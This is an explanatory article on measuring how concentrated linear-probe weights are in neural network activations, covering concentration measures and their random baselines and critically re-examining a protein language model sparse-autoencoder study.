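# Sparsity of linear probe weights: how much the largest weights carry and what that says about where a concept is encoded

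## Linear probes, their weights and the question of where a concept is encoded

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from a neural network's internal activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. To predict whether a passage is in French, for example, the probe takes the numbers that a language model computes while processing the passage, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "French". High accuracy on new passages means that the activations hold information about the text's language in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

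Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once, and made sure that the measurement never influenced the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 99% of held-out images when they read the raw input and 31% when they read the last of the layers tested. These error rates describe whole layers, but a probe also has one weight for every number it reads, so its weights might show where within a layer a concept is encoded. If a few weights are large and thousands of others are close to zero, that may be evidence that the model encodes the concept "French" in a few places. The strength of that evidence depends on what the probe reads, how its weights were obtained and what "encodes" means.

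### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations, and each entry of the vector that a probe reads is called a coordinate. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a probe can read four main kinds of coordinate.

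The *residual stream* is a running total, with one vector per token. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

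*MLP neurons* lie inside the MLP block. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the block multiplies the residual-stream vector h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry separately:

a = σ(W₁h + b₁).

The best-known σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron, and a second matrix maps a back to the width of the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The French example comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which applies probes to these neuron activations, just after the nonlinearity, in seven models of the open Pythia family.

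*Sparse autoencoder latents* belong to a separate network that researchers train after the model is finished. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a usually longer vector z in which few entries are active, and then reconstructs x from z. In the version that Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, trained on a protein language model, the two steps are

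z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The SAE has 4,096 latents, of which at most 128 are active at any position in a protein sequence. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x, in the hope that single latents will match concepts that people recognise.

*Logits* are the model's output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes them from the final residual-stream vector with a last matrix, then converts them into probabilities for the next token. In a French passage, the logits of French words tend to be high, so a probe could also recognise the language from the logits.

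### Fitting the weights

Whichever coordinates it reads, the probe has the same form:

y = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Here x is the activation vector with d coordinates, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. For example, if x = (0.2, 3.0, −1.0), w = (0.5, 2.0, 0.1) and b = −4, the score is y = 0.1 + 6.0 − 0.1 − 4 = 2. For a yes-or-no concept, the score is usually then put through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which converts a score of 2 into a probability of about 0.88 that the passage is French.

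A passage has many tokens and therefore many activation vectors. Gurnee and colleagues gave the probe the average of each passage's vectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes a baseline linear probe that scores every token and averages the scores. For a linear probe the two procedures are equivalent, because the weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. Because averaging loses detail, a probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish a coordinate that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

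To fit the probe, researchers collect labelled passages (Gurnee and colleagues took theirs from Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings) and find the w and b that minimize the prediction error on them. For classification, the error is normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. For a continuous quantity, it is the squared difference between prediction and label. Both problems are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The choice of negative examples matters as much as the algorithm, because a French probe trained only against English text might succeed by detecting that text is not English.

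When there are more coordinates than labelled passages, many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, and a penalty on the weights determines which one is chosen. Ridge regression adds λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This shrinks the weights without setting them to zero. The L1 (lasso) penalty instead adds λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which sets many weights to exactly zero.

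### Localised and distributed encoding

An encoding is *localised* if one can read the concept from one or a few coordinates and those coordinates carry it in the model. It is *distributed* if many coordinates carry the concept jointly and none suffices alone. Gurnee and colleagues found apparent examples of localised encoding, including a single neuron that is active on French text and almost nowhere else, though it also responds to French names in otherwise non-French text. They found an intermediate case for the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer each respond to the phrase, but also to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identifies it reliably, but the sum of the three separates it almost perfectly from all other observed word combinations.

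The contrast between local and distributed codes comes from neuroscience. In local coding, single cells respond to one specific stimulus. In sparse coding, a small subset of cells encodes the stimulus, and in population coding the responses of a whole brain region matter. The extreme case of local coding is the "grandmother cell", which would respond to only one person. *The Value of Failure in Science* says the idea revived when researchers recorded human neurons that responded to different pictures of one person and to that person's written name. The press wrote of a "Jennifer Aniston cell", although Quian Quiroga, whose group made the recordings, reportedly did not regard the neurons as grandmother cells in the original sense. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* notes that a separate cell for every object would limit how many objects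 a brain could recognise. A distributed code, however, needs an extra stage to read it out. A linear probe is such a readout stage, but the researcher builds it and the network may contain nothing like it.

Research on word representations uses other terms for the same distinction. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, ask whether information about grammar is "focal" or "dispersed". They call this intrinsic probing, because it concerns how a representation is organised, and contrast it with extrinsic probing, which only shows that the information can be extracted. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses the phrase "distributed or focused" for the same distinction.

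One reason to expect distributed encodings is *superposition*, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small trained networks use such nearly perpendicular directions to represent extra features when features are rare. The drawback is interference, meaning that a readout for one feature also picks up a little of the others. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) stresses.

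Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. For example, the features could be "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", each equal to 1 or 0, independent and equally common. The single coordinate is the first feature minus the second, so it is +1 for a French text that doesn't mention a dog, −1 for a non-French text that does, and 0 if both features or neither are present. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers "French" correctly except when both features occur together, which is rare if each feature is rare. A linear readout can never account for more than half of the variance in "French", however rare the features are. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which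 reviews the idea that networks store concepts as directions in activation space, likewise distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly.

Whether "few coordinates" means anything also depends on the coordinate system. A *privileged basis* is one that the architecture singles out. MLP neurons have one, since σ acts on each neuron separately and rotating the activations would change the result. In theory the residual stream has none, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. Its individual coordinates should therefore be no more meaningful than any other direction. Trained models depart somewhat from this theory, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes the departure to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates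 separately for each dimension. Even a privileged basis does not guarantee that concepts line up with coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues treat it only as the minimal condition for asking whether they do.

### Three questions about a probe

Discussions of where a concept is encoded often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether the probe's weights are concentrated depends only on w, so it can be measured from the fitted weights. One measure is the top-5% share, the fraction of the total squared weight that the largest 5% of weights hold. An early use of weights for this purpose is a 2019 method by Dalvi and colleagues, which ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights in a linear probe. According to *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), the information was spread across neurons but skewed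 towards the top of the ranking.

The smallest number of coordinates that can predict a concept depends on the activations and the labels. Finding it requires testing predictors that see only part of the vector, such as k-sparse probes, which have at most k non-zero weights. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that two of the 768 dimensions of BERT, an early transformer, largely separate the English past tense from the present. They selected dimensions by how well those dimensions predicted held-out data, not by the size of probe weights, and suspected that this criterion was more robust.

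Only an intervention can show whether the model itself uses those coordinates, by changing them and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, the model's prediction error (its loss) on French text rose by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with about 524,000 neurons, switching off one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%. This small increase could mean that the larger model hardly relies on that neuron, or that other neurons supply the same information when it is missing. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about removal experiments in general, and add that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe will detect these leftovers as readily as information the model does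 use.

Concentrated probe weights don't establish how few coordinates are enough to decode a concept, or which coordinates the model uses. Even when the weights are evenly spread, a single coordinate may be enough. Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in two multilingual models and found that the information encoded in neurons overlapped with the information the models used, but was not the same. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar with SAE latents, for a probe that tracks truth in Google's Gemma 2. The latents that aligned best with the probe's weights were mostly different from the ones the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive to.

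## Measuring how concentrated the weights are

A probe on the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of weights, so researchers summarise how unequal they are in a single number. The top-5% share takes four steps to compute:

1. Square every weight, which removes the signs and makes large weights count for more.
2. Sort the squares from largest to smallest.
3. Add up the largest 5% of them.
4. Divide by the sum of all the squares.

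For d weights, of which k make up the top 5%, the formula is

top-5% share = (w₍₁₎² + … + w₍ₖ₎²) / (w₁² + … + w_d²),

where w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest magnitude, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. Suppose a probe has 20 weights, one equal to 2 and the other nineteen equal to 0.5 or −0.5. The top 5% is then a single weight. Its square is 4, the other squares add up to 4.75, and the share is 4/8.75, or 46%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the result.

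In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula, which they call "Top-k Energy", to a language model's activations. They found that the squared activation in the final layer becomes concentrated in fewer coordinates as tasks get harder. Their shares are computed from the activations for one input, so they can't be compared with shares of probe weights.

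Tsui and colleagues applied the measure to probes on a protein language model and called it the variance explained by the top 5% of weights. "Variance" here means spread among the weights, whereas in regression "variance explained" usually refers to variance in the data. If the top 5% of weights have a share of 40%, a probe with only those weights would not necessarily account for 40% of the variation in the labels.

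The name is exact only if the weights average to zero, because their mean square is then their variance. Otherwise, the calculation would have to use (wᵢ − w̄)² instead of wᵢ², where w̄ is the mean weight. This can change the share a great deal when most weights have the same sign. A good reason not to subtract the mean is that the sign of a coordinate is often arbitrary. Flipping the signs of a residual-stream coordinate and its weight leaves the probe's predictions and the sum of squares unchanged, but it changes w̄ and therefore the centred share. The values below use the plain squares except where the mean is mentioned.

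### The share of weights with no special structure

To judge how concentrated a probe's weights are, we can compare them with independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave almost exactly like such draws, so this baseline describes a probe whose direction has no particular relation to the coordinate axes. It is a better baseline than equal magnitudes, under which the top 5% of weights would hold 5% of the total, because real weights are never that equal.

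The baseline share follows from a short calculation. Because scale does not matter, take a standard deviation of 1. Write φ for the Gaussian density and Q(c) for the probability that a draw exceeds c. The largest 5% by magnitude are the weights above c = 1.96 or below −1.96, since Q(1.96) = 0.025. With many weights, the share approaches the average of w² over those two tails, divided by the average of w² over the whole distribution, which is 1:

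baseline share = 2 ∫ w²φ(w) dw, taken from c to infinity.

The derivative of φ(w) is −wφ(w), so integration by parts turns this into

baseline share = 2[cφ(c) + Q(c)].

With φ(1.96) = 0.0584, the result is 2(0.1145 + 0.025) = 0.279. The largest 5% of the weights therefore account for about 28% of the squared weight even when no coordinate is special.

Laplace weights, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, have exponentially distributed magnitudes. The cut-off is t = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and the share is 0.05(t² + 2t + 2)/2, or 42%.

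| Distribution of the weights | Top-5% share | Top-10% share |
|---|---|---|
| All magnitudes equal | 5% | 10% |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 14% | 27% |
| Gaussian | 28% | 44% |
| Gaussian, with 35% of entries set to zero | 37% | 57% |
| Laplace | 42% | 60% |

The weights of a probe with a share of 42% could all come from one smooth distribution with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian, without a separate group of important coordinates.

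### The effect of exact zeros

Weights of exactly zero raise the top 5%'s share of the sum of squares, because they add nothing to the sum but still count towards the number of weights. If a fraction z of the weights are zero, the top 5% of all weights are the top 5%/(1 − z) of the non-zero ones. If half the weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, the top 5% of all weights are the top 10% of the non-zero ones, and their share is 44%, compared with 28% when no weights are zero. The share is 37 to 38% when 35 to 37% of the weights are zero, and 100% when at least 95% are.

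Ridge regression usually leaves weights non-zero, but it gives zero weight to any coordinate that is zero in every training example. That weight has no effect on the training error, so minimizing the penalty sets it to zero. This can easily happen with SAE latents, many of which are active only on rare inputs. These zeros raise the share even if the remaining weights are as evenly spread as Gaussian draws. To separate their effect from concentration among the other weights, one can recompute the share over the non-zero weights alone, or compare the full vector with Gaussian vectors that have the same number of zeros.

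### Short vectors

In a vector of 33 weights, about the vocabulary size of a protein language model, the largest 5% is 1.65 weights, which an analyst has to round to one or two. That choice changes the measured share more than most real differences between probes do. For 33 Gaussian weights, the largest one holds about 17% of the total squared weight on average, and the largest two hold about 30%.

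Chance also has a larger effect when there are fewer weights. The top-5% share of 1,000 Gaussian weights varies between random draws with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 5 points for the share of the largest of 33 weights.

The top share in a finite sample is also lower, on average, than the true share of the distribution the sample comes from, though it approaches the true share as the sample grows. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) proves this in the context of measuring wealth inequality. The bias is modest for Gaussian weights, with an expected share of about 25% instead of 28% when there are 20 weights. It is severe for distributions with very heavy tails. In one of the paper's simulations, the true share of the top 1% was 66%, but samples of 1,000 gave 41% on average and samples of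 10,000 gave 49%. If probe weights had tails like these, a longer vector would look more concentrated than a shorter one from the same distribution.

The same paper proves that pooling samples tends to raise the measured concentration above the average of the separate samples. Suppose two probes have the same number of Gaussian weights, but one probe's weights are ten times as large. The top 5% of weights have a share of 28% in each probe but about 43% when the probes are pooled, because nearly all of the pooled top 5% comes from the probe with larger weights. Shares should therefore be computed for each probe separately and then averaged.

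A simulation can account for the number of weights, rounding and chance together. For a probe with d weights, it draws 10,000 vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers, computes the share for each with the same rounding rule, and records the mean and the range of the middle 95% of results. For d = 1,000, this range is roughly 25% to 30%. A probe whose share falls within the range is no more concentrated than a random direction. The simulation can also insert zeros or replace the Gaussian with another distribution.

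### Other measures of concentration

The top-5% share has an arbitrary cut-off, and several common measures avoid it.

The *participation ratio* is

PR = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴.

If m weights are equal in magnitude and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly m, so it is often read as an effective number of weights. It ranges from 1 to d, the total number of weights. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, the average of w² is 1 and the average of w⁴ is 3, so the ratio is about d²/(3d) = d/3, or 333 for 1,000 weights. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) gives the same baseline in reciprocal form, 3/N for a vector with N components. The measure comes from physics, where it helped to classify atomic vibrations in disordered lattices, according to *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015). The ratio distinguishes vibrations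 that involve a few atoms from those that involve the whole lattice. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* uses it to count how many of 1,000 stocks take part in a joint movement.

An effective number depends on how unequal the weights are as well as how many are in use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies a participation ratio to the sizes of neurons' outgoing weights in a small network and finds about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, and the effective number is lower than the remaining 172 because those neurons had unequal weights. A low ratio can mean either that a few values have grown or that many others have shrunk towards zero, and the ratio alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about a related use, measuring the sensitivity of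 a model's loss to different directions in a subspace. It reports a ratio of 3.55, against 7.12 for a matched random subspace, and uses the individual values to establish that a few of them had grown.

*Kurtosis* measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a vector of d weights, kurtosis computed around zero equals d·Σw⁴/(Σw²)², which is d divided by the participation ratio, so either measure can be calculated from the other if d is known. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

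The *Hoyer measure* compares the sum of the magnitudes with the square root of the sum of squares:

Hoyer = (√d − Σ|w| / √(Σw²)) / (√d − 1).

Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* explains that the Hoyer measure is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same magnitude. A long Gaussian vector scores about 0.2. In numerical analysis, "sparse" usually means that most entries are exactly zero, but SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026) stresses that the Hoyer measure depends only on relative magnitudes, not on the number of zeros. It can therefore be used for ridge weights.

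The *Gini index* comes from research on wealth inequality. One sorts the weights' magnitudes from smallest to largest and plots the cumulative fraction of their sum against the cumulative fraction of weights. Equal magnitudes give a diagonal line, and unequal ones give a curve that lies below it. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It is 0 when all magnitudes are equal and close to 1 when only one of many weights is nonzero. For Gaussian weights it is √2 − 1, about 0.41.

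Another measure is the number of largest weights needed to reach 90% of the sum of squares, which is about 445 for 1,000 Gaussian weights. Jin and colleagues also use an entropy-based measure. They treat each squared entry's fraction of the total as a probability, compute the entropy H, and divide exp(H), an effective number of coordinates, by d. For 1,000 Gaussian weights, exp(H) is about 480, higher than the participation ratio of 333 because entropy gives small weights more influence.

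### Six axioms for sparsity

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, proposed six properties that a measure of sparsity should have and checked fifteen measures against them. They describe the properties in terms of wealth, treating the magnitude of each entry as one person's fortune. The fifteen measures include the reciprocal of the participation ratio but not the top-5% share. If we ignore ties and rounding, we can work out from the definition of the top-5% share which properties it satisfies.

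| Axiom | Top-5% share | Participation ratio | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiplying all entries by a constant changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: adding a constant to every magnitude lowers sparsity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning: duplicating the whole vector changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
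| Bill Gates: making one entry ever larger raises sparsity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies: adding zeros raises sparsity | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index satisfies all six criteria, which is why Hurley and Rickard recommend it. The participation ratio fails Cloning because duplicating a vector doubles the effective number of weights, and it fails Babies because adding zeros leaves that number unchanged. Both behaviors are reasonable for a count, and dividing the ratio by d fixes both failures.

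The Robin Hood failure comes from squaring the weights. Hurley and Rickard's counterexample changes the vector (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2). The two smaller entries become more equal, so sparsity should fall. But the sum of their squares also falls, so the unchanged entry 2 makes up a larger fraction of the total squared weight, 78.8% instead of 78.6%. The participation ratio drops slightly, from 1.523 to 1.518, which wrongly indicates more concentration. If the transfer moves squared weight instead of magnitude, the participation ratio satisfies the axiom and the top-5% share never moves in the wrong direction.

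Hurley and Rickard raise a further objection to the reciprocal of the participation ratio. In vectors that contain only ones and zeros, it hardly changes as ones turn into zeros until very few ones are left, and then it rises sharply. The ratio itself avoids this problem because, in such a vector, it equals the number of ones.

Under the Babies axiom, a measure of sparsity should rise when zeros are added, so the increase from 28% to 37% is correct behaviour. But the increase is not evidence of how the concept is encoded when the zeros only reflect which coordinates were active in the training data.

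### An example in which the measures disagree

On real data the measures often move together. Jin and colleagues compared a model's activations on questions whose context contradicted what it had learned with its activations on questions whose context did not. When the context contradicted the model, the top-5% share, the top-10% share and the Hoyer measure were higher, and the entropy-based measure was lower, which also indicates greater concentration. But the measures don't have to agree. For example, a probe might have 1,000 weights, ten of magnitude 3 and 990 of magnitude 0.3.

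The squares of the ten large weights add up to 90, and those of the 990 small ones to 89.1. The top 5% consists of the ten large weights and forty small ones, so its share of the sum of squares is (90 + 3.6)/179.1, or 52%. The fourth powers of all the weights add up to 810 + 8.0 = 818, so the participation ratio is 179.1²/818, or 39. The small weights are 99% of all weights and make up 297 of the total magnitude of 327, or 90.8%. With only two sizes of weight, the Gini index is the difference between these percentages, 0.08.

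| Measure | Ten weights of 3, 990 of 0.3 | 1,000 Gaussian weights | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5% share | 52% | 28% | example |
| Participation ratio | 39 | 333 | example |
| Kurtosis around zero | 25.5 | 3 | example |
| Entropy-based effective number | 197 | about 480 | example |
| Hoyer measure | 0.23 | 0.21 | example, barely |
| Gini index of magnitudes | 0.08 | 0.41 | Gaussian |
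| Gini index of squares | 0.49 | 0.64 | Gaussian |
| Weights needed for 90% of the squares | 801 | about 445 | Gaussian |

The measures give different results because they depend on different parts of the vector. The top-5% share and the participation ratio depend mostly on the largest weights, and in the example ten weights hold half of the squared total. The Gini index depends on differences among all the weights, and 990 of the weights in the example are identical. In a Gaussian vector, the magnitudes all differ and many are close to zero, so the smaller half of the weights holds only 20% of the total magnitude, compared with 46% in the example. Hurley and Rickard favor this behavior of the Gini index, arguing that large entries should not overwhelm small ones and that changing even one small entry should affect the result.

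As the table shows, the disagreement remains when the weights are squared before computing the Gini index. The number of weights needed to reach 90% of the squared total also agrees with the Gini index. The small weights contribute so little that 791 of them are needed in addition to the ten large ones. Whether this probe is "concentrated" therefore depends on the purpose. It has ten unusually large weights, but someone who wants to keep 90% of the squared total can discard fewer weights than with a random direction.

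If the mean is subtracted first, the top-5% share also depends on the signs of the weights. When the signs are evenly mixed, the mean is close to zero and the share stays at 52%. If all 1,000 weights are positive, the mean is 0.327, almost exactly the value of the small weights, so the small weights' squared deviations are nearly zero and the share rises to 99%.

### Reporting the whole curve

No single number describes both the largest weights and the rest, so it is better to publish the whole cumulative curve. With the squared weights sorted from largest to smallest, the curve plots the share of their total held by each top fraction of the weights. It shows every top share and the number of weights needed to reach 90% of the total, and twice the area between it and the diagonal is the Gini index of the squared weights. In the example, the largest 1% of the weights hold 50% of the total,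 compared with 8% for Gaussian weights. After that, the example's curve rises slowly in a straight line. The Gaussian curve overtakes it at about 16% of the weights, and at half of the weights the shares are 75% for the example and 93% for the Gaussian. Because the curves cross, measures that emphasize different parts of them can easily rank the two sets of weights differently.

The plot should also show the average curve for simulated vectors of the same length, with a band for their variation. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) plots similar cumulative curves for concept directions in 17 language models. Its axes are the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from each model's output layer, in order of decreasing variance, rather than neurons or residual-stream coordinates. The curves therefore show whether a concept lies in high-variance or low-variance directions. One summary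 measure is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, where more negative values indicate more weight on low-variance directions. It averages −0.28 for concept directions, but random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28. The average difference from random directions in the same model is −0.08, with the expected sign in 13 of the 17 models, so the preference for low-variance directions is weaker than the −0.28 alone would suggest.

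Acharya and colleagues also found that two summaries of the same curve can conflict. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the area was −0.16, clearly on the low-variance side of the diagonal. But the curve reached half of its total at 0.771 for both the concept directions and random ones.

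## A protein-model study of three representations

Tsui and colleagues used the top-5% share to explain an unexpected result in protein engineering. They trained linear probes on between 8 and 384 labelled examples to predict how well mutated proteins work. Probes on SAE latents usually did better than probes on the protein language model's own activations, even though the SAE probes had more than three times as many weights, which normally makes overfitting worse with so few examples. The researchers suggest that a small number of latents hold most of the useful information, because the SAE probes had a higher top-5% share.

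### The experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids. The model in this study, ESM2, learned to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as a text model predicts missing words. The labels came from six deep mutational scans, laboratory experiments that measure the fitness of many variants of one protein, meaning how well each variant does its job. Two of the scans were on GB1, a bacterial protein domain that binds antibodies. The other four were on green fluorescent protein (GFP), the human proteins DLG4 and GRB2, and a bacterial protein listed as F7YBW8.

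For each assay, the researchers took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter version of ESM2 on up to 1,000 evolutionary relatives of the protein, hiding 15% of the amino acids in each sequence.
2. They trained a new SAE on the fine-tuned model's layer-24 activations for the protein's relatives.
3. They ran the labelled variants through the model and averaged three kinds of coordinate over all positions in the protein: the layer-24 embedding (1,280 numbers), the SAE latents (4,096) and the logits (33).
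4. They fitted a ridge regression to each kind of average, with N = 8, 24, 96 or 384 labelled variants, and chose the strength of the penalty on a validation set.

The protein-model study uses SAE code adapted from *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025). That paper trained SAEs on ESM2 and found that the model represents a protein with both generic features and features specific to one protein family. Linear probes on those SAE latents also identified known determinants of a protein's heat stability and its location in the cell.

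Tsui and colleagues tested the probes on a random split of the variants and on four harder splits. In the harder splits, the test variants had mutations absent from the training set, mutations at new positions, more mutations than the training variants, or fitness scores outside the training range. They scored the probes over nine trials using the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the variants with the measured one.

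The SAE probes beat both alternatives in 67% of comparisons on the random split and in 58% of comparisons overall. With three competitors, a probe with no advantage would come first about a third of the time. The published tables for the four harder splits also allow a count of head-to-head results, with 24 comparisons per split (six assays and four training sizes):

| Split | SAE against embedding: wins, losses, ties | Embedding against logits: wins, losses, ties |
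|---|---|---|
| New mutations | 19, 3, 2 | 19, 4, 1 |
| New positions | 18, 5, 1 | 13, 10, 1 |
| More mutations | 17, 5, 2 | 19, 3, 2 |
| Scores outside the training range | 7, 12, 5 | 14, 7, 3 |
| Total | 61, 25, 10 | 65, 24, 7 |

The SAE's advantage is consistent on three of the four splits and reverses on the last, where all three kinds of probe do badly. Many of the margins are small compared with the variation between trials. On new mutations in DLG4 with 96 training variants, for example, the correlation was 0.50 ± 0.09 for the SAE and 0.47 ± 0.07 for the embedding. The tables give absolute values, apparently taken after averaging the trials. One entry is 0.05 ± 0.54, and that spread is too large for correlations between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.05. Some of the lowest correlations may therefore have been negative, which makes the counts less reliable where prediction was poor.

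### The shares and a discrepancy

The study gives two conflicting sets of top-5% shares, one in the discussion and one in the caption of a figure that plots the weights.

| Coordinates | Weights | Weights in the top 5% | Share in the text | Share in the caption | Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 4,096 | about 205 | 38 ± 9% | 37 ± 9% | 28% |
| Layer-24 embedding | 1,280 | 64 | 28 ± 3% | 27 ± 4% | 28% |
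| Logits | 33 | 1 or 2 | 31 ± 17% | 25 ± 12% | 17% or 30% |

The shares in the text and the caption differ by one point for the SAE and the embedding, but by six points for the logits. As a result, the logit weights are more concentrated than the embedding weights in the text but less concentrated in the caption. The logit difference may arise because the figure omits the 11 weights with a magnitude above 3, all of which were in logit probes. Omitting the largest weights would usually lower the share, but this can't explain the differences for the SAE and the embedding, which had no weights that large.

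The shares come from the random split and the first random seed. Tsui and colleagues calculated them for each training size but published only the averages, so the SAE's share could have been 38% throughout or, for example, 50% with 8 variants and 30% with 384. The paper's NeurIPS listing and the model page, *Sparse Autoencoders Improve Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, don't include the shares for each training size either. But the model page does have the fine-tuning weights and SAE checkpoints for all six assays, so anyone with the assay data could refit the probes and calculate the missing shares.

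### The case for a few informative latents

In this explanation, ESM2's embedding spreads information about fitness over many coordinates, and the SAE rewrites the embedding so that the biologically relevant part falls on what Tsui and colleagues call "a select few latents". A probe that relies on a few latents is effectively a simpler model, even though it has 4,096 weights, so it is less prone to overfitting a small training set and generalises better to new variants. If each important latent also corresponds to a recognisable part of the protein, changing that latent should be a good way to design new variants.

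They tested this last idea by steering. They ran the unmutated protein through ESM2, multiplied the activation of one predictive latent by a number between −3 and 3, decoded the result and ran the remaining layers to get new logits. They accepted a mutation at positions where the cosine similarity between the old and new logits was below 0.98, up to five per variant. They repeated this with different multipliers and kept the 50 sequences that the linear probe predicted to be fittest. Compared with designs that used ESM2 alone, steering produced the fittest variants in 83% of cases.

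The latents most strongly associated with fitness also made biological sense. In GFP, they included latents that respond to amino acids in the active site, which are crucial for fluorescence, and to the end of the chain, which is also known to affect it. In GB1, they were most active at sites that bind the antibody, sites elsewhere in the protein that regulate binding, or sites where the effect of one mutation depends on another.

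Separate work on the same model supports the idea that single latents track function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) matches SAE latents to biological annotations such as "ATP binding site" without using fitness measurements. Proteins lose more function in laboratory assays when a mutation pushes such a latent below its normal activation at more positions. This makes it more plausible that large probe weights on SAE latents reflect biological function, but it doesn't show how many latents a fitness probe needs.

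The steering result has two weaknesses as evidence about weight concentration. First, in most assays the fitness of the designed variants was not measured in a laboratory but predicted by a small neural network trained on the assay data, which can be wrong about variants unlike those it was trained on. One of the GB1 assays avoids this problem because it measured every combination of mutations at four positions, and steering still found the fittest variants there. Second, the ESM2 designs used for comparison came from simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often as it proceeds. Steering and annealing differ in how they propose mutations as well as in the probe they use, so steering could do better because ESM2's later layers propose sensible mutations. Linking the success to weight size would also require steering equally active latents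 with small weights and showing that the resulting variants are worse.

### How much of the excess needs explaining

In the embedding probes, the largest weights carry the share expected from random Gaussian weights. On this measure, the fitness direction has no special relation to the embedding's coordinates, which is unsurprising for a residual stream. The share in the SAE probes is about ten percentage points above the random baseline, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ±9 is a standard deviation over 24 probes, the standard error of the average is 1.8 points. Probes for the same protein are not independent, but even with six independent values the standard error would be 3.7 points.

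Still, the squared weight is spread over many of the SAE's latents. The top 5%, about 205 latents, hold 38% of it, and the other 3,891 hold 62%. A smooth distribution with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian would give the same figure.

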